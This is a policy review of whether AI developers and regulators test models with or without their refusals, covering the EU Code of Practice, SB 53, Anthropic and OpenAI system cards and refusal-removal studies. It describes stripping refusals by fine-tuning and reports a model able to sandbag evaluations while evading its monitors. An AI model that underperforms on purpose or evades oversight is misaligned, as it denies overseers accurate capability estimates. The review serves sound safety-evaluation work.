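The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models and leaves much of the detail to the Code of Practice. Companies don't have to sign the Code, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Act's rules took effect for new models on August 2, 2025. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model or ordering its recall, followed a year later. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

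The second draft, from December 2024, had the simplest rule. Bowen and colleagues quote its Measure 5.2, under which a company's report on a model would compare the assessed risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". They welcomed the rule but warned that later drafts might not keep it.

The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), appeared on July 10, 2025. Signatories must still compare two risks in their reports to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, but one of the two has changed. They now compare the risk with mitigations in place and the risk "with the model fully elicited". Elicitation means technical work to bring out everything a model can do, such as fine-tuning it or giving it better tools.

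The new wording is more demanding in one respect, because a model can be free of refusals and still perform below its best, but it is also less explicit. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers they have in mind. As with the safety-case template for cyberattacks, a company could therefore assume an unskilled attacker and argue for leaving the refusals in place. Other parts of the Code make that argument hard to defend. By default, "model" in the risk assessment rules covers the most advanced versions, including those with "limited or no" safety mitigations. Signatories must also give their testing teams enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that might artificially lower capability estimates.

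The Code also covers the safeguarded version. If a company's case for release depends on particular mitigations, it must test how well they work, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Together, these rules come close to what Bowen and colleagues wanted, though a company can use different tests for the two versions.

The rules on access are the most specific. Both internal teams and independent outside evaluators should have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". This applies to the full assessment before release. Another rule applies after release, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, gives its terms. Signatories must provide an adequate number of outside evaluators with free access to three things:

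1. the most capable version on the market, with regard to the risk in question
2. that version's chain of thought (its written reasoning), if available
3. the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations, and its chain of thought, if available

A company may set stricter selection criteria and security for the third item than for the first, and let in fewer people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a similar promise in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers.

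Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. This is a fair criticism when it comes to the number of evaluators and how deeply they can examine a model, but the Code is fairly clear about which version they should get. The larger gap is that the Code mentions a helpful-only version only "if it exists", so a company that has never made one can offer the least restricted version it has, which may still refuse. The elicitation rules don't explicitly require a helpful-only version, but they give the company a reason to do better, since it would struggle to show that it had fully elicited a model that kept declining the tasks.

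The exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one may leave another gap. A company that uses it need not arrange outside evaluations for the risk concerned, or provide the access after release. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. Refusals could distort this comparison. If the old model attempts all 100 questions on a test and gets 50 right, while the new model refuses 40 and gets 45 of the other 60 right, the new model's raw score is lower (45% against 50%), although it may be much more capable. For such comparisons, the Code takes "model" to mean a single version but doesn't specify which. It protects against this distortion indirectly, by requiring companies to run the benchmarks under its general evaluation rules, which include proper elicitation, and to leave a margin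 for measurement error.

Lighter checks during development are exempt from the detailed evaluation rules, so a company could run these checks on a version of the model that refuses and use a version that doesn't refuse only for the full assessment.

The public may not learn which version of a model a company tested. The AI Office receives the full report, including test results, how scores compare across model versions, and what access the evaluators had. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where necessary.

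### US laws and guidance

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" a list of subjects, according to the statute as quoted by METR. The law therefore lets each company choose which version of a model to test. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company's official framework under SB 53, does not specify a version. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on safety frameworks that developers write and publish.

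Bowen and colleagues found that SB 1047, an earlier California bill, did not explicitly require developers to report results from before and after mitigation. The bill would have required them to take "reasonable care" against critical harms and created a Board of Frontier Models, which might have added such a reporting requirement through guidance. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US government's center for AI testing, publishes voluntary guidance and doesn't regulate AI developers. Its guidance could still matter in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards. If NIST adopted a clear standard on testing without refusals, these developers would have to explain how they take it into account, but they wouldn't necessarily have to follow it.

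There is a reasonable case for keeping such details out of statutes. When Anthropic announced its California compliance plan, it argued for a federal law that would make safety practices visible without locking in technical methods "that may not make sense over time". Helpful-only testing is plausibly such a method, because newer training methods have already blurred what counts as a refusal. But a legislature could require developers to report which version they tested and how often it refused, without telling them how to build it. Bowen and colleagues favor mandatory disclosure to approved government bodies, along with standardized methods.

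Anthropic also proposed making it illegal for a company to lie about whether it complies with its own framework. This would give more force to a promise like OpenAI's on refusals, but only if the promise is precise enough for someone to show that the company broke it.

| Text | Date | Version to be tested | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 | Both pre- and post-mitigation, with the same evaluations | Voluntary; replaced |
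| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | One with a "negligible" rate of safety-based refusals | Voluntary |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Not specified | Company's account of how it meets legal duties |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | May 2025 | One without safety mechanisms that could hide capabilities | Voluntary; replaced |
| EU Code, second draft | December 2024 | Risk compared with and without mitigations | Draft |
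| EU Code, final text | July 2025 | Risk compared with mitigations and with full elicitation; evaluators get the version with the fewest mitigations | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| California, SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Left to the developer's framework | Binding |

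## What developers report about the versions they tested

System cards are the main public evidence of whether developers keep their promises about testing. Ideally, a card would identify the model version used in each test, give its refusal rate, and explain how it differs from the version on sale. Anthropic and OpenAI now identify the version for most of their biological tests. OpenAI gives less information about its tests of hacking and AI research.

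### What companies disclosed in 2025

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues reviewed leading developers' safety disclosures and found that companies rarely tested a model both before and after mitigation. OpenAI's report on o1 was an exception, giving scores for both versions. The review also found that testing methods varied between companies and that many results were too vague to help policymakers.

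The Future of Life Institute compared seven companies a few months later, looking at helpful-only testing among other practices. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangers such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. The other four (Meta, xAI, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI) had published so little testing of this kind that there was little point in asking which version they had tested, though they may have run tests without publishing them.

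### How Anthropic divides its tests

Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version for its weapons-related tests of Claude 3 and 3.5, and several helpful-only snapshots for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic divided the chemical and biological tests between two versions:

- **An earlier helpful-only version** took the automated tests on known biological weapons. Experts also used it in red teaming and in uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. In one trial, five teams of three worked on catastrophic biological scenarios. In another, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet.
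- **The final Mythos 5** took the automated tests on novel biological weapons. It was also the version for a "tabletop exercise", in which biologists planned a defense against a crop disease.

Anthropic said it used the final model in the second group because those tests were "not prone to refusal-based underperformance". This is plausible, since the two automated tests look like ordinary computational biology, which a model has little reason to refuse. In one, the model had to analyze and design RNA sequences. In the other, it predicted how well variants of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would package their DNA. But like other mild questions, these tests provide weaker evidence about the dangerous task itself.

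Anthropic did not run the whole set of tests on any single version, so it had to assume that results from one version also applied to the other. It acknowledges that it did not directly compare the two versions, but it expected their dangerous capabilities "to have been broadly similar".

That assumption matters most for CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic already treats several of its models as having crossed the lower threshold, CB-1, for known weapons. As MCNAIR points out in a review of the later Mythos 5.1 decision, the assessment therefore focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The helpful-only results on known weapons now influence the decision less, because Anthropic applies the CB-1 protections anyway.

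Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model was too weak at open-ended ideation and at recovering from critical errors to replace most world-class experts. Some of the evidence for these weaknesses came from red-teamers and trial participants, who generally used the earlier helpful-only version. If later training made the final model better at ideation, they would not have seen the improvement.

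The tabletop exercise gave the strongest evidence in the other direction. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs, which suggests that the model made up for their lack of specialist knowledge. This doesn't show that the final model was better than the helpful-only version, because the two versions were tested on such different tasks. Giving them some of the same tasks would have been a better test.

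It is also not entirely clear which version the biologists used. Anthropic names the final model in its main account of the tests, but elsewhere in the card it lists the exercise among tests in which participants "generally used" the earlier helpful-only snapshot. "Generally" allows for exceptions, so the two passages may be consistent.

The helpful-only version also considered refusing, or did worse than it should have, on a small fraction of biology tasks that were harmful or dual-use (having both legitimate and dangerous uses). Anthropic investigated this separately and decided that it did not significantly affect its conclusions.

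### Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic divided the tests in much the same way for Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, and explained why more directly. It found that red teaming, uplift trials and the automated tests on known weapons were prone to refusals, so it took "several scores" from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It ran the automated tests on novel weapons on the final version.

However, the summary near the start of the same chapter says all the evaluations "in this section" used the final snapshot. If "section" means the whole chapter, this conflicts with the later account. The later account is probably accurate, since it gives a reason and matches what Anthropic did for Mythos 5.

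The expert ratings of Mythos 5.1 show why readers need to know which version was tested. The experts scored the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The experts used a helpful-only version, so the 0 is more likely to mean that the model was not much use for that expert's scenario than that it refused, although Anthropic found that this version also refused occasionally. If they had used the public version, a refusal would have been a likely explanation.

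Biology experts who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to or worse than Mythos 5, even though Anthropic found modest overall gains in capability. The experts may have disagreed with the other tests, or the earlier snapshot may have been weaker than the final model.

The next models came out in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model with two sets of safeguards. Mowshowitz's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes some biology results from their system card. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed a task involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) in 16 hours without the model, but no report had yet scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

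The quoted passages use the name "Claude Mythos 5.2", which sounds like the final version but doesn't prove that the final version was tested. In the earlier card, Anthropic used the name "Claude Mythos 5" even when summarizing what red-teamers found with the helpful-only snapshot. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the new model doesn't cross CB-2, but complains that the score needed to cross it is unclear, and knowing which version was tested wouldn't resolve that.

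### Anthropic's tests outside biology

Anthropic tests the final snapshot unless it says otherwise. It uses Mythos to show the model's underlying capabilities and Fable to show what the public gets. In cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did far better than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as developing exploits (ways to take advantage of a software flaw). Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its filters detect cyber requests and pass them to Opus 4.8.

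Mythos and Fable share the same learned refusals, so the difference between their scores can't show how much ability those refusals hide, even though this looks like a comparison before and after mitigation.

For covert influence campaigns, Anthropic tested both the helpful-only and the fully trained versions of Claude Opus 5. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic used a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training". This variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

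The word "reduced" suggests that the Opus 5.5 variant had some safety training, but Anthropic says the harmlessness safeguards were "removed" from the helpful-only version of Mythos 5. Both words may describe the same procedure. If they don't, the Opus 5.5 variant may have been more likely to hold back, and its score would be weaker evidence of what the model cannot do.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. These tests measured whether the model would assist with malicious requests, so the model had to keep its refusal training. Opus 5.5 refused these requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

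### How OpenAI handles refusals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for testing a version that rarely refuses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that OpenAI now treats refusals differently depending on the test.

For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI uses four tests of practical laboratory knowledge to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known threat. As with GPT-5.4, it reports both the score as graded and a score that counts refusals as successes, so it can judge cautiously without a helpful-only version. On three of the four tests, both scores fall on the same side of the threshold.

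One weakness of this method is that OpenAI has to detect every reply in which the model held back. It uses automated probes to find refusals. On one test, it says it counts both refusals and safe completions as successes, but for the other three it mentions only refusals. If it marked some safe completions on those three tests as wrong answers, the higher score would not be a true upper limit.

Second, the higher score becomes less informative as models refuse more. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to safety training rather than greater ability. OpenAI's separate refusal tests support this explanation. On biology prompts with both legitimate and dangerous uses, Astra's safety score was 0.970, compared with 0.911 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

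**Biology, Critical threshold.** OpenAI uses four other tests to judge whether a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Because it has trained its models to refuse in many of these areas, it also reports results from a helpful-only version. Three of the four tests have scores for both Astra and the helpful-only version, and neither reached OpenAI's provisional threshold on any of those three.

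These tests measure how closely a model's predictions match laboratory data, for example on how mutations change a protein's behavior. Counting refusals as successes would be awkward because answers aren't marked right or wrong. OpenAI also needed a version without refusals because it was making an inability claim, that Astra does not reach the Critical threshold in biology.

For the fourth test, the AAV prediction task, OpenAI gives only Astra's own score. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but Anthropic's reason for using the final Mythos 5 on its own AAV task may apply here too.

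OpenAI calls the other version "a new helpful-only model" and gives no refusal rate alongside its scores. For at least one test, OpenAI's table shows the better of the two models' results, which is a sensible precaution because the helpful-only model did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

**Cybersecurity.** OpenAI doesn't say whether it used a helpful-only version for its cyber tests. This matters less because the company concluded that Astra reaches the Critical threshold, and refusals could only have made the model look less capable. In one test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and developed a working attack in 29 hours, against a build of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

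Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 internal challenges based on software similar to OpenAI's own. The 12 failures are harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't report whether any were refusals. OpenAI also trained Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, so that it can make the model more cautious with users it considers risky, and it gives selected defenders more permissive access. How readily Astra refuses can therefore depend on who is using it, and OpenAI doesn't specify which settings the cyber tests used.

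**AI self-improvement.** OpenAI also does not mention a helpful-only version in its tests of AI research ability, where it concluded that Astra falls below the High threshold. On one test, Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, below the company's indicative threshold.

Refusals are unlikely to explain this result, because debugging experiments and speeding up code are everyday work for these models and developers have little reason to train them to decline it. Sandbagging is a more serious concern. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being caught. OpenAI has not reported that Astra did this on the research tests, but testing a helpful-only version would not rule that out.

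OpenAI tests the ordinary model's safeguards separately. It switches off Astra's outer filters and tries to get harmful help from the model, using fixed prompts and attackers that adjust their approach over several turns. These tests differ from the capability tests, as the 2025 framework allows, so Astra has no full set of paired scores like o1's.

### Checkpoints given to outside testers

SecureBio, an outside tester, had access to several checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It published results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate", and for a railfree version of the same checkpoint. These two versions matched more closely than Anthropic's did for Mythos 5, where the helpful-only version came from earlier in development. But SecureBio's wording suggests that it relied on what it was told about the checkpoint's status.

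For GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only version without refusals in biology, and two configurations with safeguards. OpenAI reports that the knowledge-test scores came from the ordinary pre-release checkpoint and exclude the questions it refused. Some results on longer practical tasks came from the helpful-only version. Combining these results would mix two versions of the model and two ways of handling refusals.

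Anthropic also gives outside evaluators different versions. Depending on the test, Anthropic may provide a model with harmlessness training, one without it, or both.

### What a developer's own account can establish

Companies disclose more than they did when Bowen and colleagues did their survey. Anthropic now explains which biological tests use a helpful-only version and why, and OpenAI has published scores from both versions on several biological tests. Companies still test both versions on the same task in only a few areas, and readers will still find it hard to tell from a label such as "helpful-only" how a company made the version or how often it refuses.

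When a company doesn't mention a helpful-only version, it may not have tested one, or it may have tested one and not reported it. Anthropic, unusually, states that it did not directly compare its two versions of Mythos 5. OpenAI does not disclose whether it used a model with few refusals for its cyber results, but it may have done so, as its framework requires.

A missing helpful-only test matters most when a company concludes that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, because the test could have changed that conclusion.

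A company's account shows what it claims to have tested, and outsiders can check that account for consistency. They usually cannot confirm that a score came from the version named, or that the company chose a representative checkpoint. Admissions that weaken the company's case are more persuasive than general assurances. For example, Anthropic gains little by reporting that its helpful-only model sometimes refused.

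Even scores for released models can be hard to match to a specific version. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. If GPT-5.6 Sol has different scores in two system cards, the scores may come from different versions of the model.

In the table, "not disclosed" means the developer doesn't mention the other version in its account of the tests, and "not done" means the developer says it didn't do something.

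| Developer and model | Tests | Version that took them | Other version or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Red teaming, uplift trials, automated tests on known biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only version | Direct comparison with the final model not done |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Automated tests on novel biological weapons; tabletop exercise | Final model | Helpful-only version considered unnecessary because refusals were unlikely |
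| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Red teaming, uplift trials, automated tests on known biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only version for several scores | Direct comparison not disclosed |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Automated tests on novel biological weapons | Final model | Helpful-only results not disclosed |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Influence campaigns | Helpful-only and fully trained versions | Both reported; the fully trained model refused |
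| OpenAI, o1 | Preparedness evaluations | Versions before and after mitigation | Both reported |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Biology, High threshold | Astra, with a second score that counts refusals as successes | Helpful-only results not disclosed |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Biology, Critical threshold | Astra and a helpful-only version on three of four tests | Helpful-only result for the fourth test not disclosed |
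| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity | Astra | Helpful-only results not disclosed |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | AI self-improvement | Astra | Helpful-only results not disclosed |

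## Comparisons of the same model with and without refusals

Giving the same test to a model with and without its refusals directly shows how much they lowered its score. Researchers have done this mostly with open-weight models, and companies have published a few comparisons. Removing refusals raised some scores from near zero to high, while in other cases the model tried the task but still failed.

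### Two scores of zero

OpenAI's 2025 study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compared the ordinary gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to stop refusing, and with versions trained further in biology or cybersecurity. The aim was to find out how much harm a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing could do with the model after its release.

One biology test asks for long written answers to questions about creating biological threats. The ordinary model scored about 0% because it always refused, so its score did not show how much it knew. The version trained on biology scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

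The cybersecurity tests included five simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain many steps together to complete an attack. Without hints, every version of gpt-oss scored 0%, as did OpenAI's stronger o3 model. The ordinary gpt-oss never refused any of the cyber tests, so refusals can't explain its score. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 practice challenges, but its score on professional-level exercises rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Most of its failures came from problems such as managing its time badly, struggling with its tools, and giving up on promising approaches too early.

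Besides losing its refusals, the biology version had learned to use a web browser better and had trained on specialist data. The researchers credit most of its improvement to browsing and the loss of refusals together. It still scored below the experts on tests of finding errors in laboratory procedures, which the ordinary model rarely refused.

For its biology comparisons, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3. The biology version of gpt-oss beat it by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. With browsing, the biology version also scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. But OpenAI didn't retrain the other open-weight models, so the study probably understates what an attacker could get from them. OpenAI found that even without retraining,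 at least one of them scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

Removing refusals also let the researchers check whether filtering the training data had worked. OpenAI had roughly halved the data from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but not when training o4-mini, which was about as good on general tests. The researchers trained both models not to refuse and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. With refusals in place, they could have mistaken a low score for proof that the filtering had removed the knowledge.

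The researchers acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum performance. Their training sets were fairly small, their software tools were basic, and they didn't try restoring the data that had been filtered out. The score of zero on the simulated networks is therefore good evidence of what a similar attacker could have done with this model in 2025, but a better-equipped attacker might have got further.

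### Estimating ability without a refusal-free version

Outsiders usually can't compare a company's closed model with and without refusals. In a March 2025 study, Bowen and colleagues tested four models that newer ones have since replaced. They used multiple-choice chemistry questions to measure knowledge and a separate set of open-ended questions to measure willingness.

To make the second set, they had GPT-4o rewrite the multiple-choice questions as open-ended requests and kept only the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. They used an automated grader to judge whether each model complied.

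| Model | Correct on multiple-choice questions | Complied with open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 knew about the same amount, but GPT-4o complied at least three times as often. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1, but o1's accuracy was at least 25 points higher, so refusal rates alone would not have shown that o1 knew more.

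The main weakness is the small number of open-ended questions. A compliance rate of 10–15% is only four to six questions out of 39. For a model that complied with five, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 27%. That is precise enough to distinguish such a model from GPT-4o, but not to rank the other three models.

The multiple-choice test is also an imperfect substitute for testing a model that doesn't refuse. Picking the right answer from four is easier than producing it, and guessing gives 25% on average. The scores don't show how well o1 would have answered the open-ended questions if it had complied.

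Bowen and colleagues could check their substitute on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models. They gave five models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (weights), a little further training to make them comply. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions changed by no more than two points in any model. Refusals of the open-ended questions fell sharply, for example from 80% to 8% in the 8-billion-parameter model. For these models, then, a multiple-choice score with refusals in place was a good estimate of the score without them.

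The open-ended answers fit the argument less well. If the models had been able to answer these questions but refused, accuracy should have risen once they complied. It fell in the three smallest models, stayed the same in one of the two largest, and rose only in the other, from 15% to 23%, or about three questions. The researchers put little trust in these figures, with good reason, since the grader marked 18% of one model's answers as correct even though the model had supposedly refused 84% of the questions. The open-ended results therefore don't show that the models lacked the ability, but the only good evidence that they had it comes from the multiple-choice questions.

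### How the gap changes with model size

A larger study from the same group, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, covered Llama 3 models with up to 405 billion parameters and models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. To estimate how much dangerous help a model would really give, the researchers multiplied two scores:

*effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance*

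For biology, the researchers measured accuracy with multiple-choice questions. They looked at the probability the model gave to each answer letter, so they got an answer even when the model would have refused. They measured compliance with 283 questions about biological weapons, which another AI model had written. The safety gap is the change in the product of accuracy and compliance.

The researchers removed refusals in more than one way. The table gives results for further training on examples of compliance, a method they could use at every model size. The products are calculated from the rounded scores.

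| Llama 3 model | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Product, before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 57%, 57% | 2%, 58% | 1%, 33% | 32 points |
| 3 billion | 66%, 67% | 3%, 70% | 2%, 47% | 45 points |
| 8 billion | 73%, 73% | 0%, 73% | 0%, 53% | 53 points |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 82%, 82% | 18%, 78% | 15%, 64% | 49 points |
| 405 billion | 85%, 85% | 3%, 80% | 3%, 68% | 65 points |

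Removing refusals raised compliance by at least 56 points at every model size but barely changed accuracy. The smallest and largest models looked almost equally harmless with refusals, but the largest scored about twice as high as the smallest without them.

The gap grew mainly because larger models know more and their refusals had been hiding it. This accounts for only slightly more than half of the increase in the final product from the smallest model to the largest. The rest came from compliance, which was 58% in the smallest model and 80% in the largest. That difference partly reflects how well this removal method worked, and is little evidence of what the models knew.

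The gap didn't always grow either. It was smaller at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, because the unmodified 70-billion model already complied with 18% of the dangerous questions. An earlier model of the same size complied with 39%.

The product is a rough measure. It assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on the milder multiple-choice ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too high if that assumption is wrong. Guessing also inflates it, since a model that knew nothing and complied with everything would score about 25%.

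How testers collect answers can also affect scores more than refusals do. On multiple-choice chemistry questions, the smallest Llama model scored 40% in this study, both with and without refusals. In the earlier study by Bowen and colleagues, which used different testing software, it scored 22% with refusals and 23% without, no better than guessing. The two studies found nearly the same scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

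Removing refusals by further training also made answers to harmless trivia questions worse. On the researchers' quality score, the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 80% to 58%, and the 405-billion-parameter model from 97% to 92%. Another removal method left quality almost unchanged in the models where it worked. The drop in quality from further training did not show up in multiple-choice accuracy, so a stable multiple-choice score doesn't prove that a refusal-free version is as capable as the original.

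The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, already complied with 74% of the biological questions, so refusals concealed little of its ability. After the same kind of training, it complied with only 51%, and its accuracy fell from 51% to 45%. Testing only the modified version would have underestimated the original.

### Willingness and ability on the same task

In both FAR.AI studies, the best evidence of ability and the evidence of willingness came from different questions. *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) measured both on the same task. The researchers gave three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models 70 pieces of safe Python code and asked them to introduce a common, specified security flaw. Twenty pieces were longer web applications and 50 were short snippets. Each model attempted every piece three times before the researchers removed most of its refusals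 and three times after.

Three automated tools looked for the flaw, and two of the researchers checked everything the tools flagged.

| Model and code | Refused before removal | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, web applications | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 billion, snippets | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7 billion, web applications | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7 billion, snippets | 5% | 94% | 89% |
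| 14 billion, web applications | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 14 billion, snippets | 100% | 0% | 97% |

Before its refusals were removed, the largest model looked the least capable because it refused every request. Afterward it succeeded nearly every time. The smallest model had rarely refused, and it stayed weak. It sometimes copied the safe code and only added a comment, or edited the wrong part of the program. Carleo and colleagues conclude that removing refusals lets a model use abilities it already has but doesn't add new ones.

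The 7-billion-parameter model allows a rare comparison between a refusal-corrected score and a measured one. On the web applications, it refused 73% of the requests and succeeded on 22%, so its success rate without refusals could have been anywhere from 22% to 95%. The refusal-corrected score, which counts only the requests it attempted, was 81%, based on just 16 attempts. With refusals removed, the model succeeded on 90% of the requests. If removing refusals didn't change the model's ability, it would have done somewhat better on the requests it refused than on those it attempted.

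The same model refused only 5% of the requests about snippets, although the instruction was essentially the same. A developer who measured refusals only on snippets would have greatly underestimated how much refusals lowered the model's score on longer programs.

This is a small study of one easy task. Introducing a known flaw into code on request is much simpler than finding or exploiting one in a real system, and the results may not hold for other kinds of flaw or other families of models. The researchers also counted an output as a failure if none of the three tools flagged it, which could have hidden some successes, especially for the smallest model, where 123 of 210 outputs went unflagged after its refusals were removed. Even so, the difference between 0% and 97% is far too large to be explained by errors in the detection tools.

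### Developers' own comparisons

Companies can run these comparisons on much stronger models. OpenAI's paired scores for o1 included results on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Bowen and colleagues praised the company's specific figures and descriptions of methods. A company that tests the refusal-free version directly does not need a substitute like Bowen and colleagues' multiple-choice test. Readers can also see from the paired scores which low scores came from safety training.

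A model tested "without guardrails" may still refuse. Meta used that label for some cybersecurity tests of Llama 3.1, but Bowen and colleagues point out that the models in those tests refused persistently. Meta may have removed only some of the safeguards. A low score could then reflect either refusals or a lack of capability.

The most informative recent example is Anthropic's test of covert influence campaigns, described in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The model has to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms. It must obtain accounts, post, and track its results while the platforms ban accounts and limit its activity. In one scenario the goal is to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a political candidate, and in the other it is to deepen divisions within a country.

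Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty. The fully trained models refused to take part. Helpful-only versions did take part, and these are their median scores at the highest difficulty, out of 32:

| Helpful-only version | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
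| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The refusals had hidden a good deal of ability and differences between the models. In the voter suppression scenario, Mythos 5 scored 5.5 points higher than Sonnet 5, but a test of the public versions would have shown only that both refused.

Opus 5 got 81% of the available points in one scenario and 73% in the other. Anthropic nonetheless judged that it would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign. This version attempted the task, so its shortcomings are evidence of inability, but the scores alone don't establish that it fell well short of running a campaign on its own. Anthropic doesn't give a pass mark, so readers have to rely on the company's judgment about which missing points matter.

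Less than six weeks later, however, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. This is its threshold for a model that can run deceptive influence operations from start to finish with very little human oversight, and can build trust and change people's beliefs over time. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to distinguish between the strongest models) and the targets were simulated people.

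Both reservations are reasonable, but they do more to weaken a claim that the model lacks the capability than to support it. Simulated people may be easier to manipulate than real ones, in which case the score overstates the danger, but they may also be harder to manipulate in some ways. A saturated test also can't measure how far above the threshold a model is. Removing the refusals ruled out one explanation for a low score, but the score was not low. It is still uncertain whether success in the simulation would carry over to real people, and testing a helpful-only version can't settle that without a better test.

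If the test was already too easy to be conclusive about Mythos 5.1, the slightly weaker result for the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5 is poor evidence that Opus 5.5 lacks the ability. Persuasion trials with real volunteers on harmless topics would provide better evidence about the part of Tier 2 that the simulation can't measure.

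## What outside testers found, and what access they had

Outside testers can check a developer's claims about a model only on the versions the developer gives them. SecureBio's two assessments of OpenAI models in 2026 show how much access matters, because only the second included a railfree version.

### GPT-5.5 with the filter off

SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. Learned refusals made almost no difference on written tests. The newer checkpoint refused no questions on two tests of laboratory knowledge, 0.1% on the pathogen test, and 4.9% on World-Class Bio, which covers knowledge that only a few specialists have. It outscored every human expert on the first three tests. One expert scored higher on World-Class Bio but had answered only two questions.

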